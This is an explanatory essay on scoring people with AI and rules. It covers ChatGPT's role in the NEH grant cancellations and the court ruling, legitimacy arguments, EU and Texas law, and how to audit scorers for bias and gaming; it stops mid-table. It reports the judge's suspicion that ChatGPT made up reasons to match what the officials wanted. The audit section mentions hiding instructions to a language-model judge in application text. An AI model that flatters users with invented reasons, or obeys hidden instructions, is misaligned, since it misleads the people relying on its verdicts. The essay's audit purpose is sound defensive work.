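In the welfare scenario, no official approved the claimant's bad reputation. When the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants in April 2025, two officials did choose which ones to end, partly with ChatGPT's help. A federal court later ruled that they had no authority to make that choice.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy. Judge McMahon (2026) described how the agency normally awards them in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Experts review each proposal, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the agency's chair decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90 percent of the time.

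In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities went through the grants made since President Biden took office and rated how closely each related to DEI. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young officials from DOGE, a cost-cutting body in the White House, then took over. Neither had experience awarding grants or judging work in the humanities. Fox took the grants that staff had marked "not applicable", pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT, and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and be shorter than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted being unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither official read the applications.

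ChatGPT answered "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the project celebrated Dutch colonial culture. It also answered "Yes" for a series of talks about Chinese American veterans, but "No" for a programme in which veterans in West Texas would discuss war literature, because that one "focuses on veterans".

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, didn't know anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked the officials to spare grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". They rejected his advice and sent the cancellations with his name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

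### What the court decided

In May 2026 McMahon held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. First, Congress had given DOGE no power over the agency's grants, and a presidential order could not grant that power. Second, the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which bars the government from withdrawing support for private speech because of its viewpoint. The officials had penalised projects for seeming to favour DEI and for their association with the Biden administration. Third, the officials had denied people equal protection by sorting projects according to race, religion, sex and similar traits. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "gay", and in hundreds of cases the only reason ChatGPT gave for a "Yes" was that a project concerned a particular group.

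The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any bias against a viewpoint. Judge McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and that its classifications became the government's own once officials adopted them. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. She also suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the officials wanted and made up reasons to match. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

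The order requires the government to withdraw the cancellations, but not to pay out the money immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, and the case was still open in late August.

DOGE had announced that future grants would be "merit-based", but Judge McMahon found no evidence that anyone had compared the projects' merit. The government argued that each grant had to be examined separately to see whether it really involved DEI. McMahon answered that it made no difference whether the label was correct, so a better prompt would not have made the cancellations lawful.

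If Fox had instead asked ChatGPT which projects had the most scholarly merit, and it had ranked them perfectly, the free speech and equal protection grounds would probably no longer apply. The first ground would remain, because Congress had not given DOGE the job of judging merit either. That objection rests on American law, but four moral arguments explain why an accurate score might be wrong even where the law allows it.

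### The judge nobody appointed

Taking away someone's grant is an exercise of power over them. That power needs a source, such as a law or an agreement, and being right is not enough. As the philosopher David Estlund wrote in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A spectator may have a better view of the goal line than the referee, but can't award the goal. Similarly, an accurate scorer has no authority until someone entitled to appoint it does so.

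Joseph Raz gave a reason to doubt this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. A hiker who can't read a map should follow a guide who can, no matter who appointed the guide. If a language model judged merit better than any committee, perhaps committees should follow it too.

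But Raz's test concerns the person who follows the authority. A committee might have reason to trust the model even if an applicant has no reason to accept the committee's power over her. Raz also made an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves even if they decide less well, and a town's choice of what to honour looks like one of these. Besides, a ranking can be correct only under a particular set of weights, since Ana, Ben and Chi each come first under some weighting of care and discovery. Someone needs the authority to choose those weights, however good the scorer is.

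The argument is weaker against private rankings. A critic needs nobody's permission to rank novelists, and US News needed none to rank law schools. Yet the US News ranking changed what the schools did, just as an official ranking might have, because applicants and donors chose to rely on it. It is hard to say whose authority the magazine should have sought.

### Reasons that people can answer

One version of the cancellation letter told grantees that their work no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that there were "several reasonable causes" for ending the grant. It didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. The grantees had to sue to find out why they had lost their money. The government at first produced 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI, and produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered it to.

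People can't correct a mistake about themselves, or argue that a standard is unfair, unless they know what counted against them. If those who judge them should give them that chance, they should also give reasons specific enough to dispute. The court let Houston's teachers pursue a similar claim, that they were entitled to check their scores.

A judge's accuracy may matter more than its ability to explain itself. A patient would choose an accurate scan over a doctor who explains each diagnosis but is often wrong. Human committees also give reasons that had little to do with their decisions, so demanding reasons from a model may hold it to a standard that people don't meet.

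A surgeon can check a scan by operating, but a verdict on merit has no such check, so the main way to find an error in it is to examine the reasons. Nobody can know that a score of merit is accurate if it can't be questioned. This argument applies equally to a committee that refuses to explain itself, and it doesn't depend on people's feelings about machines.

Reasons are of little use, though, unless someone who can change the verdict reads them. ChatGPT gave a reason for each answer, and some were bad enough that McDonald objected before the letters went out. His objection had no effect, even though he was the agency's lawful head.

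### Ranking whole persons

The third argument concerns what is being ranked. Stephen Darwall's "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977) distinguishes recognition respect from appraisal respect. We show recognition respect when we give proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, for example by not lying to them, and we owe it to everyone equally. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or for how well they do something, and it comes in degrees. A judge can have little esteem for a thief and still owe the thief a fair trial.

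A score of someone's whole contribution to society appears to measure appraisal respect. It becomes a problem when officials use it to decide how to treat people in general. Meritown has the police monitor its lowest scorers, so it has begun to allocate by score the kind of respect that does not come in degrees.

Elizabeth Anderson showed in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that even a generous ranking can demean the people it ranks lowest. She was criticising philosophers who wanted the state to compensate people for bad luck, including having few talents. She imagined a "State Equality Board" sending cheques to the untalented, with letters explaining that other people put little value on what they have to offer. Every statement in such a letter might be true, and the money might be welcome, but the state would be telling some of its citizens that they are inferior. For Anderson,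 the aim of equality is a society in which people can deal with each other as equals, and such letters work against that aim even if they are accurate.

The argument that ranking damages people's standing is strong against a general score with public consequences, but has almost no force against a grade on a grant proposal. People get ranked all the time without losing their standing. The runner who comes last in a race can still vote, and nobody thinks less of her as a citizen. Because a race measures one thing on one day, she can tell herself that running isn't everything, and she may be an excellent nurse. Someone with a low score for their whole contribution can't say this, because the score is supposed to count everything they do.

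### Advantages that cross over

Michael Walzer, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), was less worried about unequal success than about what people can do with it. He argued that different goods should be distributed by different rules. Medical care should go to the sick, and public office to those who win elections. He accepted that the winner of an election has more political power than the loser, but objected if the office also gets the winner better medical care and better schools for his children.

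If Walzer is right, even a perfect measure of civic virtue shouldn't affect who waits longest at a hospital. Volunteering has nothing to do with needing a doctor, so Xiamen's quicker hospital payments for residents with enough points are a small breach of Walzer's rule. Turning children away from schools because a court has blacklisted their parents is a much larger one. EU law's definition of social scoring, which refers to "unrelated" treatment, follows a similar idea, as does part of the NEH ruling. McMahon objected that officials had treated grants as suspect because of who was president when scholars received them, which let success in politics decide a question about scholarship.

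Critics of Walzer ask who decides where one sphere ends and another begins. Some links between spheres seem fair. Israel, for example, gives registered organ donors some priority if they need a transplant, and many countries favour veterans for government jobs. Money already buys advantages in nearly every sphere, so a merit score might only give people without money another way to get them.

The Israeli rule is easier to defend than most such links because people get back the same kind of good that they offered. The case of veterans is harder, and Walzer's theory probably can't settle it without a political decision. Walzer wanted to limit what money could buy, so he would be unlikely to welcome a general merit score that could get people just as much. Such a score would be worse than money in one way, because people can lend or give money to someone who is poor, but they can't do the same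 with a good record.

### If the ranking were exact

Michael Young, the British sociologist who popularized the word "meritocracy", meant it as a warning. *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) is a satire set in 2034, in a Britain that has become very good at measuring merit, which it defines as intelligence plus effort. People at the bottom can no longer tell themselves that they never had a chance, as they could under the old class system, because they have had every chance and the tests have shown that they belong there. The book ends with a revolt that kills its narrator.

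Michael Sandel makes a similar argument about real societies in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020): the belief that success is deserved makes winners arrogant and humiliates everyone else. A more accurate ranking would not help, because people ranked low could no longer blame its errors. He proposes that elite universities reject applicants who couldn't cope with the work, then choose among the rest by lottery, so that those who got in would know they had been lucky.

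The best answer to both is that people still get ranked when no one does it openly. Until the 19th century, British civil servants often got their posts through family and friends. An 1854 government report recommended open examinations, which a capable clerk with no connections had good reason to welcome. Being turned away because of your birth is humiliating too, and you can't change your birth by studying. Hidden rankings are worse, because the people they harm may not know about them.

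This is a good defence of examinations for jobs, but it doesn't justify ranking everybody. To fill 100 posts, an employer has to find 100 people who can do the work. It doesn't have to tell the other applicants their exact places, and a country doesn't fill any post by telling citizens their ranks. Young's prediction is also a conjecture, because nobody has lived under an exact meritocracy. How much a low rank hurts presumably depends on what comes with it, so a society could make an accurate ranking less cruel by guaranteeing people at the bottom decent pay and a say in public life.

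### England's exam grades in 2020

England tried an official score that its makers defended as accurate overall. When the government cancelled school exams in the pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be too generous, so for most classes it ignored them and used a statistical model to calculate how many of each grade a school should get. The calculation used the school's results from the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams. Ofqual then assigned these grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

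Pupils got their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. Nearly 40 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. After protests outside the education ministry, the government gave way on 17 August and let pupils keep whichever grade was higher.

Ofqual's model matched national results well but was much less accurate for individual pupils. About 28 percent of its grades were an A or A*, compared with 25 percent in 2019, whereas teachers' grades would have raised the figure to about 38 percent. When Ofqual tested the model on the 2019 exams, it reproduced only about 60 percent of A-level grades exactly. But pupils had put up with inexact exam grades for years. Ofqual's own research had found that in some essay subjects, a pupil's grade matched the one a senior examiner would have given little more than half the time.

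The basis of the grades seems to have angered them. A pupil can revise for an exam, but she can't change earlier pupils' results. If nobody at her school had earned an A* in chemistry for three years, the model was unlikely to give her one, however good she was. The model also kept teachers' grades for very small classes, which are more common in private schools, so pupils there gained more.

The case also separates two of the arguments about legitimacy, that someone must have authorized the judge and that the people judged must be able to challenge the result. Ofqual had clear legal authority and had consulted the public before settling on its method, but pupils had almost no way to challenge their grades. Only schools could appeal, mostly over errors in the data or procedure, and a pupil could not argue that she deserved a higher grade. In September, Ofqual's chair told Parliament that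 it had been a mistake to think the public would ever accept the scheme.

The government's retreat does not show that people prefer a teacher's judgment to an algorithm's, because it could only raise grades and so gave no pupil a lower grade to protest against. It did disadvantage pupils from other years, whose grades now looked worse by comparison, and pupils whose teachers had been strict, but these losses were less visible.

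### Consent, competition and signatures

Asking people to agree to a score would answer part of the first argument, provided they can realistically refuse. The NEH's letters cited a termination clause in the grant agreement, but scholars who signed it had hardly agreed to let ChatGPT sort their work by an undefined term. A delivery rider who accepts an app's terms to pay the rent has also given little real consent.

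Voluntary entry works well for chess players, who can give up the game and lose nothing else. It works less well if employers or landlords can see who has stayed out. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that people may hide theirs. An employer might at first assume that hidden scores average 50, which gives everyone above 50 a reason to show theirs. The remaining hidden scores then average 25, so everyone above 25 shows theirs, and so on until hardly anyone still hides their score. Some people will still refuse on principle, and employers will assume their scores are low.

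Having many competing scorers, as Hayek wanted, helps with the third and fourth arguments. If a dozen institutions each judge one kind of work by their own standards, no single verdict covers the whole person, and a bad score from one doesn't carry over to the others. Each institution also needs less authority because it decides less. The benefit disappears if they share their scores or all rely on the same language model.

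Officials will probably be most tempted to fix a lack of authority by adding a human signature, since that is easy to do. McMahon called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf". McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but he couldn't explain why some grants were kept when similar ones were not. A signature adds authority only if the person signing holds the office named in the law, knows how the verdict was reached, and is free to refuse.

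One sign of that freedom is how often they do refuse. If a reviewer would disagree with just one verdict in 100, the chance of approving 1,000 in a row is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. A reviewer with such a record either agrees with the model almost perfectly or isn't reading the files.

Having an authorised official carefully review and sign each score could satisfy the first two arguments, because the official could give reasons and change the result. It would not address the other two. Even if an elected mayor read every resident's file, corrected the model's mistakes and signed each score, the city would still be ranking whole persons, and someone with a low score could still lose their heating discount.

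## What does the law forbid?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some kinds of social scoring, and the ban can apply even if a person reads the score and makes the final decision. A mayor's signature would therefore probably not make such a scheme lawful. In its guidelines on the Act's bans, the European Commission takes the view that the AI system's output only has to play a sufficiently important role in the decision. The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

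### The EU's ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the Act has three conditions, and a scheme breaks the law only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics.
3. The score leads to worse treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

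The first condition excludes many of the best-known schemes. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output, and its preamble leaves out software that only carries out rules people have written. Meritown's 389 rules would probably not count as AI even if Meritown were in Europe. Fidenza is in Europe, and a family can be evicted under its points card, but the card is a list of penalties that people wrote. If Fidenza replaced the list with a language model, the ban could apply to the same evictions.

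A single rating based on one specific context does not meet the second condition, which is otherwise broad. The European Commission counts volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules as social behaviour, and income, health and performance at work as personal characteristics. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label.

Being singled out for inspection by a score is enough to meet the third condition. People don't have to show harm or belong to a group that discrimination law protects, and the organisation that acts on the score can be different from the one that produced it.

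The European Commission gives examples of both kinds of bad treatment. A welfare agency would break the rule on unrelated contexts if its AI system estimated the risk of fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse or from the claimant's behaviour on social media. The example for the rule on proportion closely resembles Meritown, apart from the AI. A municipality would break that rule if it scored residents' trustworthiness on such things as too little volunteering, late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day, then withdrew benefits from low scorers or put them under surveillance.

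By contrast, a lender may score customers on their income and debts, and an insurer may charge a driver more because a device in the car recorded speeding. These data are relevant to the decision, and the consequence must be proportionate.

The ban is less clear for refugee resettlement. The guidelines allow AI systems to use data on how people behaved in a refugee camp when deciding on their resettlement, provided that the procedures in migration law are followed. But they also list resettlement among the areas where favouring some people may break the ban. Much depends on whether a law already specifies which data are relevant, so governments have some power to decide which contexts count as related. Walzer's critics asked who draws the borders between spheres. In the EU, legislatures seem to draw them first, and judges afterwards.

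Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities, so a municipality like the one in the Commission's example might pay nothing, although a court could still stop the scheme.

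The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it since 2 August 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a later analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reported that no authority had announced any action over social scoring. This may be because companies are obeying the ban, because few schemes meet all three conditions, or because regulators weren't ready. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, mentions delays in setting up the national bodies that oversee it.

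### Four cases

The table applies the conditions to four kinds of scorer. The verdicts are predictions based on the guidelines, since no court has decided these cases.

| Case | Does AI judge people over time? | Is the treatment unrelated or out of proportion? | Probably banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city's language model reads residents' records and gives the best neighbours cheaper heating | Yes | Yes, because heating bills have nothing to do with being a good neighbour | Yes |
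| An employer's AI system ranks staff by a year's work and sets their bonuses | Yes | No, if it uses only evidence about the job and the bonuses are reasonable | No |
| A funder's language model scores one grant proposal | No, it judges one document once | Usually no | No |
| A platform averages customers' ratings of a driver | Usually no, because an average doesn't need AI | Depends on what a low rating leads to | No |

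Small changes could reverse some of these answers. The employer would risk breaking the law if the system also analysed employees' social media posts, or if someone could lose their job over one missed shift. The funder would meet the second condition if its model scored applicants' past conduct instead of their proposals. According to the European Commission, the ban can cover user ratings if a platform combines them with other information and uses an AI system to analyse the result.

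The ban would probably not have stopped the cancellation of the American humanities grants if the same thing had happened in Europe. ChatGPT gave each project one label based on a short description, whereas the ban is aimed at systems that assess people's behaviour over time. The ban therefore does little to prevent careless one-off judgments.

### Do reward-only schemes escape?

China's central government told cities to use personal points only for rewards. But a scheme that only gives rewards may still fall under the EU's ban on social scoring, because the European Commission reasons that rewarding some people, for example with priority for housing, means treating others less favourably.

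But the law also allows an online shop to offer faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little. The shop uses shopping data to make a decision about shopping, and everyone else can still return goods in the usual way. A city could probably also give its most reliable volunteers first choice of volunteer training courses. Giving them cheaper heating is different because heating is unrelated to volunteering.

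Small, unrelated rewards are the hardest to classify. Suppose an AI system picks out helpful residents and the city sends them free museum tickets. The Act sets no minimum size for unfavourable treatment, so on a literal reading the residents without tickets have a complaint. A court might well avoid that conclusion, perhaps by finding a ticket too trivial to count. Until a court does so, a cautious city would allocate the tickets by lottery among everyone who volunteered.

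### What data protection law adds

Customer ratings have already led to a very large fine under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

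In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events from 2018 to 2022. The authority found that Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, that it closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about this. Uber has appealed. According to a news report carried by Euronext, Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief.

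The finding under Article 22 covers how Uber made these decisions, but not whether a low average rating is a good reason to take away someone's income. Uber could presumably keep the same cut-off if a person with the power to overrule it reviewed each case. This review would help a driver whose low ratings came from one drunk passenger more than a driver whose customers are biased. The racial gap on the home repair platform showed up only across thousands of ratings, so a reviewer looking at one driver's file could not detect that kind of bias.

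Employers and lenders often buy scores from other companies, which can make it unclear who made the decision. The Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the words of the Future of Privacy Forum's summary. Otherwise only the lender would owe the woman an explanation, even though SCHUFA was the one able to give it.

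A company that sells language-model scores of job applicants can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by leaving the final decision to the employer. If the employer nearly always follows the score, the seller may legally be the one making the decision.

A second ruling, from February 2025, covers what people can find out about their scores. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles behind her score. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or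 court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

The owner of a language model can follow the Court's suggestion fairly easily by changing one fact in a rejected applicant's file, running the model again several times and reporting how often the verdict changes. It is much harder to state the principles the model actually applied, because the reasons it gives when asked may have had little to do with the score. An honest explanation would therefore rely on the reruns.

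### Couriers and drivers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through apps. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human may suspend or fire them (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). Workers can also contest important decisions and ask for a human to review them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, or use personal data to predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union.

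Mistaken deactivations seem to be common, at least outside Europe. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. People who lost their accounts may have been more willing to answer the survey, but even a much lower rate would justify having a person review each deactivation before a worker loses a week's income.

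A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and workers generally can't rely on it against a private company until their country has passed a law to implement it. Only four of the 27 member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to a report published the next day, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and a few already had laws covering parts of the directive. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that studies working conditions.

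The Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays. Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late with a directive on whistleblowers. Until the national laws are in force, a courier in Berlin can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state.

### Jobs and schools have to wait

The Platform Work Directive does not protect office workers or students. The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, evaluates employees, decides on admissions or grades students' work. These systems are legal, but the companies that make and use them must, among other things, manage risks, check the quality of the data and ensure human oversight.

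The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force and moved the date for employment and education systems to 2 December 2027. The European Union justified the change partly on the grounds that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause, and the ban on social scoring did not change.

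For another year, then, an employer in the EU can have an AI system rank its staff without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the ranking uses only evidence about the job, the social scoring ban won't apply either, so employees will have to rely mostly on data protection, discrimination and employment law. The amendment does help with detecting and correcting bias, because it lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for that purpose under strict safeguards. Without this data, an employer can't find out whether its scorer treats groups differently.

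### Texas, UNESCO and the AI developers

Texas has had its own ban on social scoring since 1 January 2026, under the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Its wording is close to the EU's, but it adds a third kind of bad treatment to the EU's two, which is any violation of a person's constitutional or legal rights. It also doesn't require scoring over a period of time, so a single judgment could be enough. The ban covers only government bodies, and only if they intend to assign a social score, so a Texan whose landlord or employer used such a score would have to rely on another law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

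UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used the strongest wording. Its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring at all. All 193 member states adopted it, including China, where some cities were scoring their residents at the time. The recommendation isn't binding, so governments gave up little by adopting it.

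AI developers also restrict what customers may do with their models. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibits evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, and names social scoring as an example. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibits scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. OpenAI's rule is broader than the EU's because it does not depend on what happens to the person afterwards. Read literally, it might rule out ordinary staff appraisals, which the company probably didn't intend. Anthropic's rule might let a town score residents who had agreed to it, whereas the EU ban has no exception for consent.

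These policies can work faster than a court, since a developer can close a customer's account in a day. But the developer usually sees only the text that a customer sends to the model, so it may not know whether a request to rate someone's helpfulness comes from a charity choosing its volunteer of the year or a city deciding whose benefits to cut. The developer can also rewrite its policy whenever it likes, and it can't cut off a city that runs a downloaded open model on its own computers.

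## How could bias, gaming and lack of legitimacy be audited?

Laws and usage policies protect people only if someone can tell when a scheme breaks these rules. An audit is a planned test of a scorer, by someone free to report failure, against criteria fixed beforehand. Suppose an auditor is testing a scheme in which a city gives 20 residents a year a civic award and a grant of €10,000. Five hundred people apply, each with a two-page account of what they have done for the city and a letter from someone who knows their work. A language model scores every application from 0 to 100, and the 20 applicants with the highest scores win.

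### Records that differ in one trait

The most direct test for bias is to give the judge two copies of an application that differ only in one trait, such as the applicant's name or neighbourhood, and compare the scores. Researchers have long tested employers with invented CVs, but sending one employer the same CV twice would reveal the experiment. A language model normally carries nothing over from one request to the next, so Howell and colleagues could give one the same papers under different names, and they found that it favoured famous universities.

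One pair proves little, because scores also vary by chance. Suppose the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 points, as they would if each score had a random error of about 7. To detect an average difference $\delta$ of 2 points, the auditors need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2.8^2 \times 10^2}{2^2} = 196 \text{ pairs}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the auditors an 80 percent chance of finding a 2-point bias if one exists. The pairs should come from 196 different applications, because running one application 196 times would show only how the judge treats that applicant.

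Because only 4 percent of applicants win, a loss of 2 points out of 100 matters. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 12, it cuts a person's chance of winning from 4 percent to about 2.8 percent.

A city that wanted the audit to find no bias could pay for a smaller test. With 50 pairs, the auditors would miss a 2-point bias about seven times in ten. They should therefore report the range of biases that fit their data and pass the judge only if that range excludes 2 points, not merely because they found "no significant bias". With 196 pairs, the range extends 1.4 points either side of the estimate. If the estimate were 1 point, the range would include 2 points and the auditors would need to test more pairs.

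Testing more traits also requires more pairs per trait. If the auditors test ten traits, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, a perfectly fair judge has a 40 percent chance of failing at least one test. They can reduce that chance to about 5 percent by allowing each test only a 0.5 percent risk, but they then need 333 pairs per trait.

Paired records also miss some kinds of bias. A judge that undervalues childcare would pass the test, because it would give a man and a woman the same low score for the same childcare. But women would still get lower scores as a group if they do more of it.

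### Equal errors or equal averages

To look for this kind of bias, the auditors can compare the judge's scores with human verdicts for each group. Suppose that a panel reads 100 applications from each of two districts without seeing the scores, and finds 40 deserving applicants in Northside and 20 in Southside. The judge gives deserving applicants 70 points on average and everyone else 50, wherever they live. The district averages are then

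$$\text{Northside} = 0.4 \times 70 + 0.6 \times 50 = 58$$
$$\text{Southside} = 0.2 \times 70 + 0.8 \times 50 = 54$$

The judge treats equally deserving people alike, yet Southside's average is 4 points lower. The city could close the gap by adding 4 points to every Southside application, but deserving people from Southside would then average 74, compared with 70 for deserving people from Northside.

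Shortlists raise the same problem. Here the judge shortlists 80 percent of the deserving applicants and 10 percent of the others in both districts:

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Deserving applicants shortlisted | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Other applicants shortlisted | 6 of 60 | 8 of 80 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 38% | 24% |
| Share of the shortlist that is undeserving | 16% | 33% |

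The error rates are equal, but applicants from Northside are more likely to be shortlisted, and those who are shortlisted are more likely to deserve the award. No adjustment can make the districts equal on every row as long as they have different shares of deserving applicants and the judge makes mistakes.

The city has to choose which row matters most, preferably before it sees the results. With an award, the worst mistake is probably to overlook someone who deserves it, so deserving applicants should have the same chance in both districts. But this check relies on the panel to judge correctly who deserves the award. If the panel undervalues childcare too, its verdicts will match the judge's and the auditors will find nothing wrong.

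### Which places can be told apart

The judge's scores put every applicant in a place from 1st to 500th, even if the scores aren't precise enough to support such an order. Let an applicant's true score be the average they would get if the judge read many equally fair accounts of their work. If true scores have a standard deviation of 10, and each actual score has a random error of about 7 as before, these are the ranges that should contain an applicant's true place 95 percent of the time:

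| Place by score | Range for the true place |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1st to 44th |
| 20th | 3rd to 191st |
| 250th | 64th to 436th |

The person who wins the last grant has less than a one-in-three chance of truly belonging in the top 20. The range of ranks is widest in the middle because the same error moves someone there past many more people. About 20 people share each point of true score in the middle, compared with about four near the top-20 mark.

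Published rankings of schools and surgeons have the same weakness. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) examined the exam results of 325 British schools and colleges. After adjusting for pupils' earlier results, they could not distinguish between the schools in about two thirds of all possible pairs.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also looked at a New York State programme that ranked heart surgeons by how many of their patients died, adjusted for how ill the patients were. They could confidently place only five of 17 surgeons in the top or bottom half, and a more cautious method reduced this to two. Other researchers had found that 46 percent of the surgeons switched halves within a year, and took this as a sign that the adjustment for illness was poor. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter thought such movement was inevitable in any ranking of people who perform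 about equally well.

Ranks based on little data are even less reliable. Marshall and Spiegelhalter warn in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* that rankings may unfairly penalise or credit institutions with few cases. An applicant whose only evidence is a short letter faces much the same risk.

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommend using rankings as "screening instruments" to find extreme cases that deserve a closer look. The city could have a panel read the 100 highest-scoring applications, which on these figures would include about 18 of the true top 20. The panel could then draw lots among applicants it can't separate. The city should list the winners alphabetically, and it has no good reason to tell any applicant their exact rank, such as 250th.

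### Paying people to cheat

A judge that is fair and reasonably precise in its first year may get worse as applicants learn what it rewards. To detect this, the auditors need evidence the judge has no access to. Each year they could choose 200 applicants at random, phone the people those applicants say they helped, and rate what they hear. The ratings have to stay out of the formula, or applicants would start coaching the people the auditors call.

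If the correlation between the scores and the phone ratings falls from 0.6 in one year to 0.4 in another, chance alone would produce a change that large less than one time in 100. With only 50 calls a year, chance could easily produce it. A real fall can also have a harmless cause. If weak applicants stop applying, those who remain are more alike and harder to tell apart. Scores that climb every year while the phone ratings stay flat are more suspicious.

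New York's surgeons seem to have provided an example. The programme adjusted their results for conditions that raised a patient's risk of death, so reporting such a condition improved a surgeon's adjusted result. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter cite figures showing that reported congestive heart failure rose from 1.7 percent of patients in 1989 to 7.6 percent in 1991, after the programme began. More careful record-keeping might explain part of the rise, but a real increase of that size in two years is unlikely. Records from doctors outside the programme would have helped to settle the question.

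Auditors can look for ways to game the scores before applicants find them. They can give testers a set of old applications and pay them for every point they add to a score without changing what the applicant contributed. The testers could reword the account, use a chatbot, hide instructions to the judge in the text or invent a grateful neighbour. Paying by the point matters because a tester on a flat fee has less reason to keep trying than an applicant who needs €10,000.

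For comparison, the auditors could add a year of volunteering to the same applications. If an afternoon of rewriting raises the score by 8 points and the year of volunteering raises it by 5, the city is mostly rewarding people for how they write.

### Authority, reasons and appeals

A judge could pass all these tests and still have no right to rank anyone. The auditors can count some of the things that bear on legitimacy, but not all of them:

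| Question | What auditors can measure | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
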